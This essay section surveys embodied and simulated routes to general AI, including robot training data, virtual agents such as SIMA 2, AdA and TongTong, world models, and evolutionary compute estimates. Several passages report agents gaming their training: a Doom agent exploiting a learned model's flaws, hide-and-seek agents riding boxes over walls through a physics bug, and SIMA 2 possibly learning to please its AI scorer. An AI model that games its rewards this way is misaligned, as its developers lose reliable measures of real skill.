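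In 2023, Danny Driess and colleagues trained Google's PaLM-E, the model that became RT-2, on robot tasks together with web data. It did more than twice as well on the robot tasks as when it learned from robot data alone. But the training also cut the smallest version's performance on text-generation tests by about 87%, and the largest version's by about 4%. A big enough model could apparently learn to control a robot without forgetting much, but its language ability showed no sign of an overall gain.

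Developers have since found ways to limit the damage. During π0.7's training, corrections to the action expert do not reach the language model it relies on. The language model learns from a compressed version of the robot's movements, along with text and questions about images from the web. This is meant to preserve what the model already knows. Developers would have less reason to limit the effect of robot experience on language models if it reliably made them smarter.

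*Robo2VLM* (2025), from Ken Goldberg's laboratory, may come closest to a positive result. It turned 176,000 recordings of real robots into about 685,000 questions, such as whether a gripper had a firm hold on an object. Training on these made a model better at answering questions about space and contact. The robot data helped, but the test questions were similar to those the model had practised. The model also learned from recordings rather than by acting, so a laboratory could use the same method without owning a robot.

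A better experiment would compare two copies of the same model, one trained further on robot experience and the other on an equal amount of video, using tests of physical reasoning that involve no robots. No one seems to have published such a result. Astra's collision with the tower suggests that a difference might appear in reasoning about contact and force. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to a weak sense of both, but they acknowledge that poor vision or clumsy controls could also explain them.

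The lack of evidence that a robot's experience makes it smarter is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Robot datasets are still tiny compared with the web, so any effect on a large model's reasoning would be hard to detect in a test. Robotics companies are also trying to sell robots that work, so they may not have measured reasoning. But the web's benefit to robots was obvious as soon as someone tested it, and the robot route to strong AI depends on robot data improving reasoning by enough to matter.

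### Brooks's doubts about touch

Brooks, who built Cog, is now one of the best-known critics of humanoid robots. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that developers are collecting the wrong data, because videos of people working don't record touch. The skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensors that respond to light touch. In one experiment, a person whose fingertips had been numbed took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. Brooks thinks that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture the right signals, and that they have no comparable tradition for touch.

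He also thinks that walking humanoids are too dangerous to be near. A robot on two legs needs a lot of energy to stay upright, and a tall one can hurt someone when it falls. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from any full-sized humanoid that walks.

π0.7 is a partial reply to his argument about touch. It receives camera images and joint positions but no signals from the skin, because its robots have none, and it can still fold shirts, peel vegetables and make espresso. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a product page, promises "human-level dexterity" with complex hands, though without any success rates. Cameras on the wrists can show when an object is slipping, and a robot that can try again may not need to feel everything the first time.

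But a grip that is a centimetre off will usually do for a shirt. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, which include fastening screws and turning a key, none of the ten highest-ranked models succeeded more than about 20% of the time. Cameras therefore seem to be enough for many household tasks, but Brooks may well be right about the harder ones.

His criticism also affects the case for reaching strong AI through robots. The best reason to expect something from robots is that they could learn how things feel and respond to force, but a robot without a sense of touch learns little of this. For now, a robot's experience is largely video with a record of its movements. Better artificial skin might therefore help more than a larger number of robots.

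### Why China expects AGI to need a body

Many Chinese scientists and officials are more hopeful about robots. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, collects their statements and policies. It contrasts them with the main view in the United States and Europe, where leading companies consider language models the most promising way to AGI.

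Several of the scientists think that language models lack physical interaction with the world, which more data can't give them. Lu Cewu and Wang He call this lack a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argues that human intelligence depends on both the brain and learning through interaction with the physical environment. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has called embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably.

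Hannas and colleagues also list some theoretical advantages. An embodied system could draw data from the whole world, and real-world constraints would make it less likely to invent facts. It could learn social skills from the people around it, and a network of robots could pool what they learned. Pooling already works, as π0.7's transfer between robots shows. The claim about invented facts is much less certain, because physical feedback can correct a robot's mistake about where a cup is, but not about the date of a battle.

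Not everyone they quote is claiming that the decisive learning must come from a body. The neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming expects humanoids to be among the most active fields of the next five to ten years, but says that a language model could serve as the robot's brain, which is compatible with the laboratory route. In China, "embodied" also covers virtual bodies, such as that of the simulated child TongTong, so some of this enthusiasm is for the simulation route.

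Government support in China has grown quickly. Beijing's city government named embodied intelligence as a new path to general AI in May 2023. In October 2024 China's national standards library issued a guide that grades embodied systems in stages, ending with AGI. In February 2025 Beijing adopted a plan for about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027. A month later, the prime minister's annual report to the legislature mentioned embodied intelligence for the first time.

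These policies show what China is willing to fund, but they are poor evidence of where AGI will emerge, because China has good reasons to want robots anyway. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, points to labour shortages and rising wages, and lists AGI only as a possible benefit. Hannas and colleagues themselves caution that giving AI a body will not automatically lead to AGI, and that much of the research may only produce more useful robots.

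China's leading language-model companies came to robots later. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were hiring researchers to build models for robots. DeepSeek wants to give its models "eyes and a body", according to InternetUA's summary of the report, *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026). Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's job advertisement describes understanding and changing the physical world as a key step towards AGI. DeepSeek had already bought about 2% of the robot maker Unitree for roughly $21 million and invested in the startup Grid Robotics, according to 凤凰网's *教完聊天教干活* (2026).

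The timing suggests that these companies are following the success of general models at least as much as the theory that intelligence needs a body. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October GPT-6 had already helped robots to plan and find their way around. According to minutes from a DeepSeek investor meeting in May, which 易 cites, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expected to approach AGI through language models, then step-by-step reasoning, agents, continual learning and self-improvement, with embodied intelligence last. MiniMax, another Chinese company that is hiring people to develop a robot "brain", says it currently does this research mainly in digital environments.

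## Can a simulated world train a general intelligence?

Agents that practised only in simulated worlds have beaten the best chess programs and learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles within a few attempts. None has learned to reason about much outside its own world. Newer agents such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 can reason and hold a conversation, but they got those abilities from a language model before they entered a game.

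### Goertzel's virtual pets

In 2007 and 2008 Ben Goertzel argued that a good place to raise an AI was an online world such as Second Life, where people met and built things through characters called avatars. He thought an AI should have a body because typed messages alone gave it too little information. But robots still had trouble seeing and moving. Ward (2007), in *Online worlds to be AI incubators*, quotes him as saying that virtual robots were "a lot more practical". IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a summary of one of his talks, adds that a shared online world would let AI researchers collaborate on a large scale.

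Online worlds were also full of possible teachers. Goertzel's company, Novamente, planned to sell virtual pets that their owners would train. *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) later made the general case for teaching AI systems. It argued that people and animals rarely become very intelligent without parents, teachers and companions to raise them, but that developers of learning systems usually leave out this kind of upbringing.

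The owner of a Novamente pet taught it tricks by demonstrating them with an avatar. The program searched for a procedure that reproduced each one, and the owner rewarded good attempts and corrected bad ones. According to *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008), the agents learned "simple tricks and communicative acts", and the company hoped to build from these to human-level conversation.

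In *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues describe a virtual dog that could follow typed commands and answer questions about its surroundings. When someone typed "From here I can see a tree and a ball" and then "Grab it", the dog fetched the ball, because its software ruled out the tree as something the dog couldn't pick up. A standard language program would take "it" to mean the tree. The dog could also answer "What is next to the tree?" with "The red ball is next to the tree."

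The dog's knowledge of its world helped it understand language, but people had written many of the rules that turned sentences into meanings and back. Goertzel and colleagues called these rules a stopgap. The dog could answer only questions about things it had directly perceived. If it found an answer but had no rule for putting it into words, it replied, "I know the answer, but I don't know how to say it."

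Goertzel had told the BBC that Novamente already had "a pretty fully functioning animal brain", and that he wanted to make talking parrots next and then virtual babies. The dog fell far short of an animal brain, but its failure is weak evidence against virtual worlds because the learning methods of the time were poor. Goertzel and colleagues weren't sure that such worlds were rich enough to produce a powerful AGI, and they were also connecting the dog's program to a humanoid robot.

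### Would an AI raised among people be friendlier?

Goertzel also hoped that growing up among people would make an AI safer. *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente* proposed making most of the system's first tasks social. The system would help people or other agents reach their goals, rather than having to survive on its own, and would learn to cooperate as it learned everything else. Because what is right often depends on the situation, it might learn more from many situations involving people than from a list of rules.

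Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, but they thought developers could make friendliness more likely. One of their nine suggestions was to give an AI plenty of ethical interaction and instruction suited to its stage of development.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that raising an AGI in a loving human family would not be enough to make it safe. Children respond to a kind upbringing partly because they are born with social drives, such as caring what others think of them. A machine has only the drives its builders give it, so the same upbringing could teach it how people behave without making it care about them.

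An online crowd may not teach an AI as a loving family would. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from conversations with the public. Within a day, users had got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. The approach Goertzel argues for therefore works best as one safety measure among several, with teachers the developers choose carefully.

### From one game to millions

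AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had no teachers. For chess, it started with the rules and no human games at all. Its neural network looked at a position and estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. Training repeated this cycle:

1. The program played against itself. Before each move, it ran 800 searches through possible continuations, guided by the network, and favoured the moves that worked out best.
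2. The training program adjusted the network so that its first impression of each move came closer to the result of the search, and its forecast came closer to the actual result of the game.
3. The better network then guided better searches, which gave it better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

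Chess suits self-play unusually well. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, so the skill transfers perfectly. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

In 2021 DeepMind tried to train one agent to play many games. It built XLand, a program that generates simple 3D worlds with ramps, walls and coloured shapes. Each goal combined basic relations, such as "be near the purple sphere and keep the yellow pyramid off the floor", and each player could have a different goal. The training program tested new tasks and kept those that the agent sometimes did well but had not mastered. It dropped tasks on which an agent that did nothing would score just as well.

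Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. In tests, the agents earned some reward on every new task except a few that even people found impossible. They could also take part in hide and seek and capture the flag, which DeepMind had kept out of training. Earning some reward is an easy standard to meet, however. It is more impressive that, with half an hour of further training, the agents learned some complex new tasks that an untrained agent could not learn at all.

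AdA, the "adaptive agent" that followed in 2023, had to discover the rules for itself. In the new version of XLand, touching two objects together might create a third or make both disappear, and the agent wasn't told which. It had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. DeepMind trained it on tasks drawn from a pool of billions, again favouring those at the edge of its ability.

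DeepMind then gave AdA new tasks and stopped changing its network, so anything it learned had to be held in its memory. AdA tried combinations of objects and adjusted its actions based on the results. On a set of tasks that DeepMind designed by hand, it improved over the first few attempts about as quickly as human players.

AdA is the best evidence that simulation can teach an ability as general as learning from experiments. But it did this only among coloured shapes, and it couldn't have explained what it was doing or applied the method to a broken kettle. General models have since learned something similar in a different way. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI may well have trained it on other games.

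### SIMA 2

DeepMind's SIMA agents play ordinary video games. The first version had learned more than 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder, by March 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that an agent trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the missing game as an agent trained only on that game. Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 and described it as a significant step towards AGI (*SIMA 2*, 2025).

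SIMA 2 sees the screen as a player does and has no access to the game's internal data. It writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The technical paper, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), describes its training:

1. People played seven commercial games and three research environments while the team recorded their screens and controls. Sometimes one person gave instructions and another followed them.
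2. Gemini, Google's language model, added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings, because players don't normally explain what they are doing.
3. The team trained a small version of Gemini on these recordings, mixed with some of its original training data so that it would forget less.
4. The agent then practised tasks that a program could check, and earned a reward when it succeeded.

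SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people knew the games well, but they had to meet the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without those limits.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the first SIMA did so in two. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, so the Viking game ASKA, released in 2024, was a fairer test. In ASKA, the agent could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. People new to the games also found them hard, completing about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts.

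SIMA 2 could also improve without human examples. One copy of Gemini suggested tasks in ASKA, the agent attempted them, and another copy watched the video and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on these attempts and their scores. On a fixed set of tasks, it went from passing less than a quarter to passing all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players.

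Gemini's scores may be too generous or inconsistent, and an agent trained on them could learn to score well without playing better. But the team also had the improved agent play through the early stages of ASKA under human instruction. Within an hour it built a shelter, which the original SIMA 2 had not managed, so at least some of the improvement was real.

### What did the games contribute?

Without game training, the small version of Gemini succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks that a program could check, and a larger version at 7.0%. So SIMA 2 learned nearly all of its ability to act from the games.

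Training does not seem to have improved the model's reasoning. Its scores were lower than the original Gemini's by about 8% in programming, 15% in competition mathematics and 20% on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and they might be smaller in a bigger model. Written tests could also miss an improvement in spatial reasoning, which the team didn't test separately. Still, if practice in a simulated world were a route to general intelligence, some improvement in reasoning ought to appear.

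Most of SIMA 2's game data were recordings of people playing, so the agent learned largely by imitation, and the games were mainly a place for people to demonstrate what to do. SIMA 2 learned to use a keyboard and mouse from the games, but it relies on Gemini to converse, plan and understand that a "house colored like a ripe tomato" is red. By that comparison, it is a product of the laboratory route.

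Simulated worlds may be becoming less important even for teaching an AI to act. The SIMA Team concluded from Gemini's low scores that competent action does not emerge from current pretraining on language and images. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra had a higher average score on RoboDojo than the best specialized robot model, although the researchers hadn't trained it for the job.

Some evidence suggests that games can improve reasoning. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play a three-card version of poker against itself. They report that its scores rose by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although it had practised only poker. They also found that it calculated expected values and worked through cases in both the game and the tests.

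That is the kind of transfer the simulation route needs, but the result is hard to interpret. In the same year, other researchers found that a related Qwen model improved greatly at mathematics even when they rewarded it at random. Some of the gain from poker may therefore have come from drawing out abilities the model already had. The poker was also entirely in text, so any benefit came from competition with clear rewards rather than from a virtual body.

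### Worlds that a model generates

People have to build games like ASKA by hand, which limits how many worlds an agent can practise in. DeepMind's Genie models generate playable worlds instead. DeepMind calls world models a "key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because they could supply an unlimited curriculum of simulations, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports.

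The original Genie, from 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of videos of platform games. The videos didn't show which buttons the players had pressed, so Genie had to infer the actions:

1. One network looked at successive frames and picked one of eight codes to describe what had changed.
2. Another network had to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier ones and the code. With only eight codes available, each came to stand for a common action, such as moving left or jumping.
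3. A third network learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code.
4. When someone played, their button press selected a code, the model generated a frame, and the cycle began again.

DeepMind has published less about how later versions work. Genie 3, from August 2025, also generates a world frame by frame, using a description, the earlier frames and the player's latest action. It produces 24 frames a second and keeps no separate 3D map. If you look away from a house and then back, it is still there only because the model can refer to frames from up to about a minute earlier.

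Google released Genie 4 in October 2026 with sound and more realistic physics, at first only to selected testers (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). It can reportedly keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3 (gen-ai.news, *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds*, 2026). In November Google opened it to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

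The SIMA Team has already trained an agent, SIMA 2, in such worlds. It practised in city scenes from Genie 3, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop, and Gemini again set the tasks and scored the attempts. The agent's scores rose by 25 points or more on many of these tasks. It also improved on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

These tasks mostly involved finding things, which requires little physics or memory. The SIMA Team calls Genie a "universal world model", but that seems premature for a world that lasts a few minutes. An agent can learn to find a mushroom in two minutes, but it can't learn about slow consequences, as a child does when a seed sprouts a week after she plants it or when she breaks a promise and loses a friend.

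### Practising inside a learned model

An agent can also train entirely inside a model's predictions, without ever using the real game. Danijar Hafner and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned as follows:

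1. A world model trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play until it could predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's action.
2. The agent learned to imitate the recorded players, and the model learned to predict when a step such as collecting wood would earn a reward.
3. The developers then froze the part that predicted the world. The agent practised inside it by reinforcement learning, using the predicted rewards.
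4. Finally, they tested the agent in the real Minecraft.

In 1,000 hour-long test games, the agent made an iron pickaxe, the tool it needed for diamonds, in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A good human player does far better, but no earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the game itself. The agent was also more successful after practising inside the model than after imitating recordings alone, so the simulation contributed to its skill.

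A robot could benefit from the same method, since mistakes inside a model don't break anything. But the model learned what Minecraft is like from recordings of people playing, so practice in it can't reveal anything about the game that couldn't be found in those recordings or reasonably guessed from them.

A learned model also makes mistakes, and an agent that trains inside it can learn to exploit them. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a model of the shooting game Doom, where it had to avoid fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and it survived for an average of 2,086 steps. The trick didn't work in the real game, where the agent survived for 193 steps, slightly fewer than one that moved at random.

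Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that no trick would work reliably. The agent now survived for only 918 steps in the model, but for 1,092 in the real game.

Simulators with hand-written physics have the same problem. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide and seek with movable boxes. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet weren't on the ground, so some seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, a clever trick that wouldn't work in the real world.

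### Closing the sim-to-real gap

In simulation, MIT's cheetah robot got 100 days of running practice in three hours, as Freethink's *Does AI need a “body” to become truly intelligent?* reports. The skill then has to work on a real machine, and the sim-to-real gap has three main causes:

- **Wrong settings:** the simulator includes friction, weight and motor strength, but its numbers are slightly off. If a foot swings at 2 metres a second and the real motor responds 20 milliseconds late, the foot is 4 centimetres from where it should be.
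- **Missing physics:** the simulator leaves something out, such as the way a rubber sole deforms. Contact is especially difficult, because tiny differences in where two surfaces meet can decide whether an object slips. Boyuan Chen, a roboticist at Duke University, told Freethink that even a bouncing ball is hard to simulate well.
- **Different pictures:** simulated images look cleaner than a real camera's.

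The main remedy is domain randomization. Ordinary training looks for the control program that earns the most reward in one version of the simulator. With domain randomization, engineers look for the one with the best average over many versions:

score = average of R(π, ξ) over many random choices of ξ

Here π is the control program, ξ (xi) is a set of simulator settings, and R is the reward the program earns with those settings. Suppose the friction of the real floor is 0.6 but the simulator's is 0.8. A robot that trains only at 0.8 may learn a stride that slips at 0.6. If the simulator uses a new value between 0.3 and 1.2 for each practice run, the robot has to find a stride that works at all of them, and the engineers don't need to know the true value.

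The method works for pictures too. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the network could locate real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

Engineers have to choose the range carefully. If it is too narrow, it may not include reality, and if it is too wide, the robot may learn a cautious shuffle that works on ice but is slow everywhere else. OpenAI trained its robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube by starting with a single version of the simulator and automatically widening the range whenever the hand did well. The network also had a memory, which let it adjust to whichever version it was in, much as AdA adjusts to new rules.

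In December 2025 Younggyo Seo and colleagues reported training humanoid robots to walk in simulation, which took 15 minutes on a single gaming graphics card. They simulated thousands of robots at once, varied the physics, roughened the ground and pushed the robots at random. The resulting programs worked on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

Randomization helps much less when the simulator lacks the relevant physics, because no choice of friction will make a rigid simulated towel fold like cloth. Engineers can partly correct for missing physics with real data. In the 2025 project ASAP, Tairan He and colleagues recorded how a real humanoid's movements differed from the simulated ones, trained a network to reproduce the difference, and added the network to the simulator for further practice.

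The gap between simulation and reality matters less for strong AI than for robots, but an agent with false beliefs about physical contact or cloth would reason badly about them even if it never left the simulator.

### What a simulated world leaves out

An agent can learn things from a simulator that the simulator's makers didn't know. The rules of Go fit on a page, but AlphaZero discovered consequences of them that people hadn't found in thousands of years of play. An agent trained in a simulator built from well-understood physics could likewise learn things about bridges or engines that no engineer had noticed.

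An agent can't discover facts that don't follow from the rules of its simulated world. It couldn't learn from a physics simulator that milk goes sour or that people resent queue-jumpers unless someone had modelled how bacteria spoil milk and how people react to unfairness. A strong AI needs an enormous number of such facts, and writing them all into a simulator would resemble Cyc's attempt to write down common sense. Generated worlds avoid this work. Genie, for example, learns from recordings what a kitchen usually contains. But that knowledge comes from recorded data, which a language model could also learn from directly.

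People are the hardest part to simulate. In 2023 Meta added human avatars to Habitat, its simulator for household robots, so that virtual robots could practise working alongside people. Chen doubts how much robots can learn this way, because people differ in their goals and abilities and nobody can write down all the social norms they follow. A robot that practises with an avatar may learn to keep out of a person's way in a corridor, but not to notice when that person is upset.

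Language models could simulate the people more convincingly. In the same year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a virtual village with 25 characters run by ChatGPT. When they gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the others spread invitations and some of them turned up at the right time. An agent trained in such a village might learn a lot about social life. But its neighbours' behaviour would be based only on what the language model had learned from human writing, and would reproduce the model's mistakes. Goertzel's plan to fill a virtual world with real people avoided this problem, but the agent would have to learn at human speed.

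### TongTong, the virtual child

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has come closest to building one of Goertzel's virtual babies. In January 2024 it unveiled TongTong, a simulated little girl who lives in a virtual home. The institute's director, Zhu Song-Chun, compares language models to parrots, which need many examples and repeat what they hear. He would prefer an AI like a crow he describes, which learned to drop nuts on a road so that cars would crack them. The crow had no training data for this, only a goal and the ability to work out causes.

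BIGAI says that TongTong has values of its own and uses them to set itself tasks. When its developers give it a liking for tidiness, it straightens a crooked picture, fetching a stool if it can't reach. It also wipes up spilled milk without being asked. The institute compared the first version to a child of three or four and the second, in 2025, to a child of five or six.

These ages are the makers' own claims. Even if they are accurate for household chores, a real five-year-old can also make friends, tell lies and learn to swim. To measure progress, BIGAI researchers have published the Tong test, which places an AI in changing virtual scenes and grades its abilities and values on five levels. The test is a reasonable proposal because an agent can't pass by memorizing answers. But BIGAI built both TongTong and the test, and no outside group seems to have published results for the agent.

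When TongTong fetches a stool in a demonstration, viewers can't tell whether the agent worked out the solution or its developers had prepared for that situation. To find out, outsiders would have to test the agent in a home they had designed, with problems its developers hadn't seen. They would also need to know whether it uses a language model for conversation and planning. If it does, its good sense about milk and stools may have come from text, as SIMA 2's came from Gemini.

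## Could general intelligence arise without being designed?

On all three routes, people set out to build a capable system and choose what it trains on. Two other hypotheses don't require this. Strong AI might evolve in a simulation, as human intelligence evolved on Earth, or it might arise from many limited agents that trade and divide up work. Simulating evolution in full would take about 100 trillion times as much computation as the largest known training run, and the evolving worlds people have built so far stopped producing anything new without coming close to producing a mind. A network of agents is more plausible, but it would get most of its ability from models that laboratories trained.

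### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aeroplanes. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that intelligence can't be extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find it by some method. In the other, engineers copy the process itself by breeding programs on very fast computers, and only this approach would produce a mind that nobody had designed.

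Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Intelligent observers would still find that it had evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. So the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence in such cases. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if tails, and you are one of them. According to the self-indication assumption, you should favour possibilities in which more people like you exist, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. If you use only the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists, and heads and tails stay equally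 likely.

The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which there are more observers like us, so it makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily. For the same reason, it makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many such observers, if we gave that any chance to begin with. Anyone who distrusts the assumption because of this second conclusion would need evidence from biology to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

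Each step towards intelligence could have happened once among our ancestors by luck, but our existence doesn't require any step to have happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably doesn't require extraordinary luck.

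Luck could still have played a part in other steps of evolution. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, all these animals inherited a nervous system that evolved only once, and none of them reached human-level intelligence. Octopus intelligence may also work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended much further, just as a chess program can't grow into a general reasoner.

The timing of evolution provides a little more evidence. Suppose intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so if there were many steps, the rare planets that completed them would usually do so near the end of their habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, only 21% of the successful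 planets would have finished as early as ours, and with 20 steps, about 1%. So there were probably only a few hard steps, though any one of them could have been extremely unlikely.

### The cost of repeating it

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed:

1. The first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
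2. Most of our ancestors in that time were tiny, so she took the nematode, a small worm, as typical and assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment.
3. She assumed that each one's nervous system did the equivalent of 10,000 calculations a second, which makes 10²⁵ a second for the whole population.
4. Multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ calculations a second gives 10⁴¹ calculations.

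Including larger brains doesn't change this estimate much. By her figures, the brains of all the people alive today perform a total of about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations a second, slightly less than those of the worms. Shulman and Bostrom started from insects and got a much wider range. They estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ in total.

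The largest training run in Epoch AI's database is GPT-6 Astra's, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, Our World in Data reported in December 2026. Compared with Cotra's estimate:

10⁴¹ ÷ (9.4 × 10²⁶) ≈ 10¹⁴

About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no figure for training computation, so someone may have done a larger training run. Even a run 100 times larger would fall short of 10⁴¹ by a factor of a trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Reaching 10⁴¹ at that rate would take 20 years, and companies would have to keep raising their spending steeply throughout.

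Engineers could need far less computation than evolution did. They don't need to evolve digestion or an immune system, and they can reward intelligence directly, whereas in nature the drawbacks of a bigger brain often outweigh its benefits. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A reduction of 14 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's estimate down to about the size of Astra's training run, while a reduction of 5 would leave it out of reach for a long time.

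Other considerations increase the computation or time needed. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) objects that she counted neurons but left out the complex world around them, which a computer would also have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that this world would need to be realistic, and thought that one designed to reward reasoning might work better. Engineers could avoid simulating a world by evolving real robots, but robots operate in real time, so this might take millions of years. And if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, engineers might have to simulate a huge number of planets.

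Cotra had spent less time on this estimate than on her others and didn't think evolution was the best guide to what AI would need. For comparison, she put the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 at about 10²⁴. Astra's training used roughly 900 times as much, so the computation behind today's AI is far closer to that of a human upbringing than to that of evolution. One likely reason is that these systems learned from people whose brains had already evolved.

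### Parasites, swimmers and obstacle courses

Small evolving worlds have existed for decades. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put an 80-instruction program into a simulated computer called Tierra. The program only copied itself, with occasional random errors. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted old and faulty programs to make room. Ray set no other goal, so the programs that copied themselves best became common.

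In Tierra, 45-instruction programs soon appeared that couldn't copy themselves and ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Ray had not written these parasites. Some hosts then became resistant, and others evolved ways to make the parasites copy them. But Tierra never produced anything like a brain, and evolution there eventually produced only minor variations.

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control circuits of virtual creatures together. The creatures were made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world, and he bred those that did best at a task he chose, such as swimming. In a typical run, 300 creatures evolved for 100 generations. Some swam like snakes, and others walked or hopped. In another experiment, they competed for a cube. They also exploited mistakes in the simulated physics, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did 25 years later.

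Sims's creatures had a fixed task. In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, in which the tasks evolved as well. Each obstacle course came with its own simulated two-legged walker:

1. The program made altered copies of existing courses, for example with wider gaps or taller stumps.
2. It kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, much as XLand later did with its games, and preferred those that differed most from earlier ones.
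3. Each walker practised on its own course.
4. From time to time, the program tried walkers on each other's courses and replaced any that a newcomer could beat.

Exchanging walkers between courses was important. One walker on flat ground learned to shuffle with a knee on the floor, which worked well enough that it never improved. A descendant that moved to a course with stumps had to stand up, and when it returned to flat ground, it was faster than the original. POET also produced walkers for courses so difficult that walkers trained on them from the start got stuck.

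### Why evolving worlds run out of ideas

Tierra rewarded little except copying, and a program can get only so short before it stops working. Sims's swimmers had little left to gain once they swam well. POET described its courses with a few numbers, such as the height of a stump and the roughness of the ground, so every problem it could pose was some combination of these.

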